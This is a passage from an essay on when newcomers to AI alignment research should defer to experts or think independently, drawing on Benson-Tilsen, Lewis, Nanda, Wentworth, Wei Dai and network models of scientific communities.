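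After a proposal fails, he wants them to draw a general conclusion, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then attack that too. Someone who has done this a few times will have their own reasons for thinking alignment is hard, which the student above mostly lacked. But a beginner can reject a good idea because of a bad objection, and can't discover the mistake by experiment because nobody can yet build the system in question. The obvious remedy is to ask a more experienced researcher to check, but that reintroduces some deference.

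His reading list has a similar difficulty. He recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and suggests "not reading very much more", because nobody has written down the answers or even a good list of the problems. A newcomer who reads mainly one author, even without deferring to him, will probably pick up his background assumptions, which are what Benson-Tilsen most wants people to question.

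### Finding time and money for it

A commenter on *Abstract advice* asked how someone with a talent for this work could show it without working their way up through more conventional research. Benson-Tilsen said he considered this a big problem and had no clear answer. He had suggested to about ten people that they get some job, spend five hours a week on alignment research from scratch, write about it, and do more if they made progress. He didn't know whether this had worked for anyone. It may have worked for a few people who ended up at MIRI, including himself, though at least some of them were doing something unrelated, such as software engineering or graduate school. He guesses that people who take jobs close to AI safety tend to adopt their employer's opinions.

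Five hours a week is about 250 hours a year, so it would take eight years to match one year of full-time work. This seems less suited to solving anything than to finding out whether you want to do more. Benson-Tilsen also says that he can seriously investigate only one thing at a time, even when he pushes himself, which is another reason to prefer a job that leaves your mind free.

The more expensive route is to pay newcomers for one to four years of fresh investigation, which he calls the obvious guess at how to test whether someone can contribute. He had argued for this in 2024, in the comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a report by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. The report drew on interviews with 31 people in the field, and the funders among them wanted more proposals on a few existing research directions "rather than a profusion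 of speculative new agendas". Benson-Tilsen wanted a bright young person to be able to ask for three years to think about the problem from the beginning, with one year's salary up front and a review before renewal. He would move a lot of money from existing research to pay for this.

Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that this sounded like funding more exploratory PhDs. Benson-Tilsen doubted that PhD students would be free enough, since their supervisors and conference reviewers would expect publishable results. He knew of about a dozen professors on one list of possible supervisors, and guessed that one or two of them would happily support exploratory work. Kidd also questioned whether no-questions-asked stipends would help people who had no mentor and no way to get useful feedback.

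Refine, an incubator at the AI company Conjecture, had earlier tried something similar on a smaller scale. It aimed to help researchers develop their own, radically different agendas. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), none of the five participants in its only cohort met that target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, blamed the programme more than the participants. He said he had advertised mostly on effective altruist and rationalist sites and had not given participants a thorough model of the problem early enough.

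Five people are too few to settle much, because a programme that succeeded with one participant in five would still get no successes from a group of five about a third of the time. Benson-Tilsen thought Refine had been far too short, and he proposed the easier test of whether participants seemed well on their way to promising new directions. "More established alignment thinkers" would judge this. That is a sensible way to review a grant, but it gives newcomers a reason to find out what the established thinkers want.

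### Teaching people not to defer

Benson-Tilsen has mentored people at MIRI, MATS and several other programmes. He describes newcomers at workshops asking established experts, himself among them, what was important and what they should work on. He tried to get them to see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to" and why that mattered, but he writes in *Tools for deferring gracefully* that he never really figured out how.

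A former mentee replied that people can realise they are deferring, disapprove of it, and do it anyway, because social pressure and grantmakers both push them to. People who openly refuse to defer have to be ready to explain their entire argument from scratch to anyone who asks, which their peers don't have to do. Someone else agreed that this makes many of the tools fail, at least when one person uses them alone. The mentee's comment is one person's account, but it fits what the funders told MATS. It also suggests that the tools depend on listeners who accept "I'm deferring" and "I disagree" as respectable answers.

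*11 ways to be less deferential*, a LessWrong post from May 2026 that grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is more concerned with confidence. It says intellectual deference is probably a form of ordinary deference to status. It encourages people to accept that they are ignorant and have views anyway, and to think about high-level questions, such as whether to stop AI development, that don't require keeping up with technical news. When someone seems to make no sense, it recommends considering that they may really not be making sense before concluding that you are a fool. The post overlaps with Benson-Tilsen's tools on one point, telling people to mark information they pass on without understanding, for instance by saying "something something". But its suggestion that being out of the loop can help you form your own views is riskier than his advice to study what others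 have learned, because someone who hasn't heard the standard objections may repeat an old mistake with more confidence.

In 2026 the organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on the fundamental problems of alignment, ran into much the same difficulty as Benson-Tilsen. They told their thirty participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers say it helped to state outright that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing that anyone could make much headway on in a month. They believe participants ended up thinking more freely, but admit they can't measure this. When asked whether they would recommend the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10, which shows that they liked it but not that they became more independent. They also still deferred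 to the organisers about which kind of research matters. AFFINE now plans workshops on Builder/Breaker and a fellowship that would pay for longer periods of thinking.

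## When is deferring the better choice?

Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, defends a very strong form of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks that on almost any question you should go by the balance of opinion among people who can judge it at least as well as you can, and give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally good judge.

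### Accuracy and discovery

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After they discuss everything they have noticed about one tree, Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because over thousands of such trees, averaging would give smaller errors than leaning towards either of them. Adam has no reason to think he is more reliable than Beatrice, so he should say 60% too. If he stays higher because the leaf shape convinces him, he counts the leaf shape twice, since it already went into his 80%.

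Crowds can do better still. If people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average of 100 guesses has a typical error ten times smaller than a single guess. This depends heavily on independence. If each person's typical error is $\sigma$ and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ guesses has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

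If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 people's estimates reduces the error by only 29%, and adding more people barely helps. Lewis recognises this problem and asks people to act on their all-things-considered view but report what they believe from their own reasoning alone, so that others can combine the reports properly.

Averaging can also go wrong when people have seen different evidence. In one EA Forum user's example, two people start with odds of 1:6 on a claim. One finds evidence that takes her to 2:1, and the other, using separate evidence, gets to 1:2. Averaging their probabilities would take her from 67% down to 50%. But his evidence also favoured the claim, by a factor of three, so she should go up to 6:1, or 86%. She can work this out only if she knows his starting odds and what evidence he saw. Lewis accepts that simple averaging fails in some cases of this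 kind.

Stefan Schubert, a longtime writer on effective altruism, thinks many effective altruists defer too little. In the comments on the 2022 EA Forum post *Deference Culture in EA*, he argued that people generally give their own beliefs too much weight, and that effective altruists have probably only partly corrected for this. He said he couldn't prove this with examples, because whether someone deferred too little depends on who was right about the underlying question. But he often saw newcomers criticise established strategies without considering that others might have thought about them for longer.

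Someone replied that experienced people had advised against founding several organisations that turned out to be very valuable, and gave the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. Schubert had already warned that anecdotes wouldn't settle the matter. The same critic argued more convincingly about expertise, saying that people often assume somebody has examined a question thoroughly when nobody has.

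Lewis's rule also requires you to choose the experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was coming. You had to know that the question was about physics to know whom to ask. AI timelines raise the same difficulty. Superforecasters have good track records on other questions, and heads of AI companies have inside information, so you have to decide which matters more. One EA Forum user who couldn't decide half-joked about assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around the result. The same user later concluded that deferring well takes a good deal of thinking about AI itself.

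If everyone adopts the expert consensus, nobody will find out where it is wrong, even if they have chosen the best experts. Lewis grants this and proposes that people develop their own theories while believing that the consensus is more likely to be right. He isn't sure that many people can keep this up, and suspects that groundbreaking researchers may have to be overconfident.

Lewis and Benson-Tilsen would object to much of the same behaviour. Lewis complains that effective altruists and rationalists ignore outside specialists but fawn over a few leaders of their own. He also calls his own field close to preparadigmatic and worries that its founders' early opinions could steer it in the wrong direction.

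### Pressure on newcomers

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote in 2022 that advice to think for yourself can do harm. When he was entering AI safety, people told him to form an inside view. He took this to mean that before he graduated, he had to work out whether AI risk was real and which research would help most, even though the experts disagreed. He became anxious and paralyzed, and almost gave up on the field.

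It helped Nanda to learn that he could postpone the question. He did three research internships in a year, knowing that he could go back to a career in finance. He also heard from a researcher at OpenAI whose own views had formed gradually on the job. Nanda then joined Anthropic without being sure that it was his best option, and his views became clearer as he worked. He compares developing an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes years and usually concerns a much easier question than whether AI threatens humanity.

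Nanda also argues that it can make sense to adopt a view you think is probably wrong. Suppose ten good researchers hold ten different views, and a newcomer can't tell who is right. If someone asks her for a forecast, she should give each view 10%. But Nanda thinks she will get much more research done if she picks one researcher at random and fully adopts that person's view.

Picking one agenda at random beats dividing her time among all ten only if progress grows faster than effort. If a tenth of her time on the right agenda produces a tenth of the progress, the two are equally good on average. If it produces only a hundredth, because she never learns any agenda properly, picking one is ten times better. The second case seems closer to how research goes. So rolling a die may be a reasonable way to choose a first project, though averaging gives better forecasts. Benson-Tilsen would worry that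 after three years of acting on the view, she would forget that she never gave it more than a 10% chance.

Shah, whose example of Alice and Bob concerned this choice, replied to a later post by Nanda. He thought the main reason to form an inside view was that it leads to better research, whether or not it makes your beliefs more accurate, and that Nanda had left this out. He couldn't immediately think of anyone who had done great independent safety research without an inside view. Nanda agreed that people who want to lead research need one, and said he had undersold this. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, who he thought faced the same pressure to form one. This surprised Shah, who suggested that those people need only understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions.

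Nanda guessed that perhaps 40% of people trying to build inside views have problems like his, though he mostly hears from those who do. Shah, by contrast, formed his views largely by shutting himself in his room for months to read and think. Benson-Tilsen's instruction to "defer as little as possible" might suit someone like Shah but paralyse someone like Nanda. It would be less daunting for someone who also took seriously Benson-Tilsen's advice to investigate borrowed assumptions gradually.

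### When independent thinkers agree

Benson-Tilsen thinks deferring makes a group explore too little, which suggests that people who think for themselves will explore more. John Wentworth's experience with newcomers to alignment research is a reason to doubt this. In September 2022 he wrote that most of them arrive with "the same few Bad Ideas". He guessed that about 75% of those from machine learning first propose training an AI to help align AI, for instance by finding flaws in another system's plans. People with a background in theory tend to reinvent methods for inferring human goals from human behaviour, as Wentworth had done himself.

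He was arguing against funding everyone who wants to try alignment research. A funder who can't tell which projects will succeed might still do well by funding many different approaches, but the newcomers' approaches would mostly be the same. Even if they hadn't copied anyone, their similar training would lead them to use similar tools.

It is less clear that the common idea was bad. One commenter objected that these proposals were reasonable research topics, though not yet solutions. The idea has since had some success. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, AI agents found ways to reduce known alignment failures when researchers gave them an agreed score to improve. This result doesn't settle the harder case, in which an AI helps align a system much more capable than its overseers and nobody can reliably check the work. So the newcomers had a useful idea, though it may not be enough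 for the problem Wentworth cares about. If 75 out of 100 people try it, the group also learns much less about other ideas.

Wentworth tentatively estimated that newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work, and that his summer training programme had saved the median participant about three of those years. He judged progress by the quality of participants' project ideas, and they had spent days practising how to predict his objections, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had matured or had learned what he likes. However, he reported that when he disagreed with participants, they sometimes said they had predicted it, which suggests that they were keeping his opinions separate from their own.

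The Refine incubator was a more direct attempt to get variety, but none of its five participants developed a radically different agenda. Its organiser wanted "unorthodox shapes of minds", but according to Conjecture's retrospective, the applicants were alike in many ways, and attracting linguists or sociologists would have required targeted outreach. He also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because he thought it passes the hard question of what alignment requires to the next generation. Refine had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether more deferential participants would have done worse. The result does fit Wentworth's explanation, since people recruited from the same few communities had much the same starting point.

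Deferring can even increase variety if people defer about who should do what. Schubert pointed out that effective altruists have, to some extent, encouraged others to start independent projects, so someone who follows that advice may do something new. Nanda wants enough people working on every serious agenda, and he thinks newcomers can help by choosing the one that suits them and deferring to whoever runs it.

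### Judging strategy for yourself

In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai objects that people making a career of AI risk could have become experts on strategy first. He lists what he considers Yudkowsky's mistakes, says he argued against them at the time, and asks why others hadn't noticed them. According to Dai, Yudkowsky planned to win by building safe AI first and didn't worry enough that this would inspire others to build AI too. Dai says Yudkowsky also thought a small team could win that race while doing the extra work that safety requires, and expected faster progress on problems such as decision theory.

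Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions could take a career, and that he couldn't have settled them when he was starting out. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young when he did much of his strategic thinking, and that those who came later could build on his writing. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should investigate the crucial questions in their field, but thought nobody could do this for every question at once. He said "all you get to pick is which things you invest in undeferring", and in what order.

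So Dai and Benson-Tilsen are closer than they first appear, since Benson-Tilsen also thinks the deference to Yudkowsky did harm. They still disagree mostly about which questions to examine first, and Dai has a strong case there. The choice between technical research and persuading the world not to build AGI determines the purpose of the rest of a career. Spending six months on that choice wouldn't have made anyone an expert, but it would have shown them how much their plan depended on trusting Yudkowsky. Dai's own objections show that an outsider could question the strategy at the time, but not that a typical newcomer would have. People also still dispute whether all the items on his list were mistakes.

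Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky was better at explaining the strategic background than at choosing a strategy. A similar disagreement had come up on the EA Forum in 2022, when a critic of Yudkowsky's forecasts argued that being among the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone's probabilities reliable. A defender replied that in a new field deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention. The two views are compatible, since a newcomer could let Yudkowsky persuade her to study AI takeover without adopting his estimate of how likely it is.

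### Different jobs

On the EA Forum copy of Benson-Tilsen's essay, a reader asked how someone following its advice would answer a person who refused to wear a mask because they wouldn't defer to experts on COVID-19. Montgomery replied with the rule described earlier, about the number and confidence of experts, which puts masks and vaccines among the subjects on which people should normally defer. Cotton-Barratt's exception for preparadigmatic areas also supports deferring on masks. A person deciding whether to wear a mask also has to act today, and is very unlikely to discover anything about epidemiology by refusing.

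*Deference Culture in EA* makes a related point with cars. Someone who has never looked under the hood should defer more to a mechanic than someone who has spent thousands of hours repairing engines, so the same advice can't suit both. Another EA Forum user developed this into an account of three roles:

- A *decision-maker*, such as a funder, needs accurate beliefs and should defer whenever others probably know better. Other people should be wary of deferring to her in turn, because her opinion is partly a copy of theirs.
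- An *expert* provides judgements for others to rely on, so she should report her independent impression or the strength of her own evidence.
- An *explorer* looks for ideas the group has missed. She can be wrong about most things if she is right about something important that everyone else has wrong, and she should avoid searching where others already are.

The same person may play all three roles in a week. A researcher might explore an odd idea in the morning and defer to her colleagues in the afternoon when she advises a funder. The user who proposed the roles doubted that people can keep their independent impressions separate from their all-things-considered views for long, which would make switching roles difficult.

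The case for explorers depends on whether a group would otherwise settle too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a computer model in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007). In a medical version of the model, doctors have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then revises her view based on her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. If they all come to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one again, so they never find out if they were wrong.

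Suppose the new drug is better, with a success rate of 50.1%. A batch of 1,000 patients will still have more failures than successes about 46% of the time. If all the doctors see all the results, an unlucky batch can lead them all to stop testing the new drug at once. Some of them won't see those results if each doctor hears from only two others, so they will keep testing. Zollman found that less connected groups were more likely to reach the right answer but took longer to do it.

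*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. The benefit of sparse networks appeared only when learning was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and options that were nearly equal. With 100 doctors and batches of 1,000 patients, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the sparse group 100%, but the sparse group took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20. If the new drug worked 55% of the time, only about one in 1,500 batches of that size would mislead a doctor, so there would be little reason to limit communication between doctors.

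The doctors in this model share data but never adopt each other's opinions, so the model is only indirectly relevant to deference. It shows that even a group that reports all its evidence can stop exploring too soon, because people's beliefs determine what they test next. Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than keeping people uninformed. Some researchers can keep testing the less popular option while seeing everyone's results, which is roughly the explorer's job.

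Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews the later work and concludes that diversity helps on difficult problems. In several experiments, limiting how much people could see of each other's solutions sometimes improved the group's results. He adds that some ways of preserving diversity can leave a community polarised. In models where people only pool their existing opinions, groups do best when their most connected members are also the most reliable, which favours organising a community around a few experts, provided it has picked the right ones.

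Zollman's doctors eventually see whether their patients recover, but alignment researchers can't yet run the equivalent test on far more capable systems. More time spent disagreeing might therefore not bring them any closer to the answer, even though alignment's few researchers and ambiguous evidence might seem to put it in the range where keeping people apart helps.

A more recent model, which also uses Benson-Tilsen's example of phlogiston, supports deferring. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated sixteen agents who could believe either the phlogiston theory or the oxygen theory. Eight observed how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. The other eight observed whether it gained mass, which only the oxygen theory predicted. When the agents shared only what they expected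 under each theory, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

So people whose own evidence can't decide a question may need to hear which conclusion others have reached, as well as their reasoning. Sharing support made almost no difference to the mass observers, who favoured oxygen either way, as one would want from the group with the better evidence. But Hallgren and colleagues gave the agents two fixed theories, one of which matched the simulated world. In a field without a paradigm, the right theory may not have been proposed yet, and the agents in this model had no way to propose one.

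Somebody therefore has to pay explorers whose ideas will probably fail. Funders usually make this decision, and their role is to defer. Nanda would fund nearly every safety researcher with an agenda, including those whose agendas he thinks are worthless. Wentworth's estimate suggests that this would fund many people with the same idea. A funder who accepts both views would have to look for people with different starting points, and would need to know the field well enough to recognise them.
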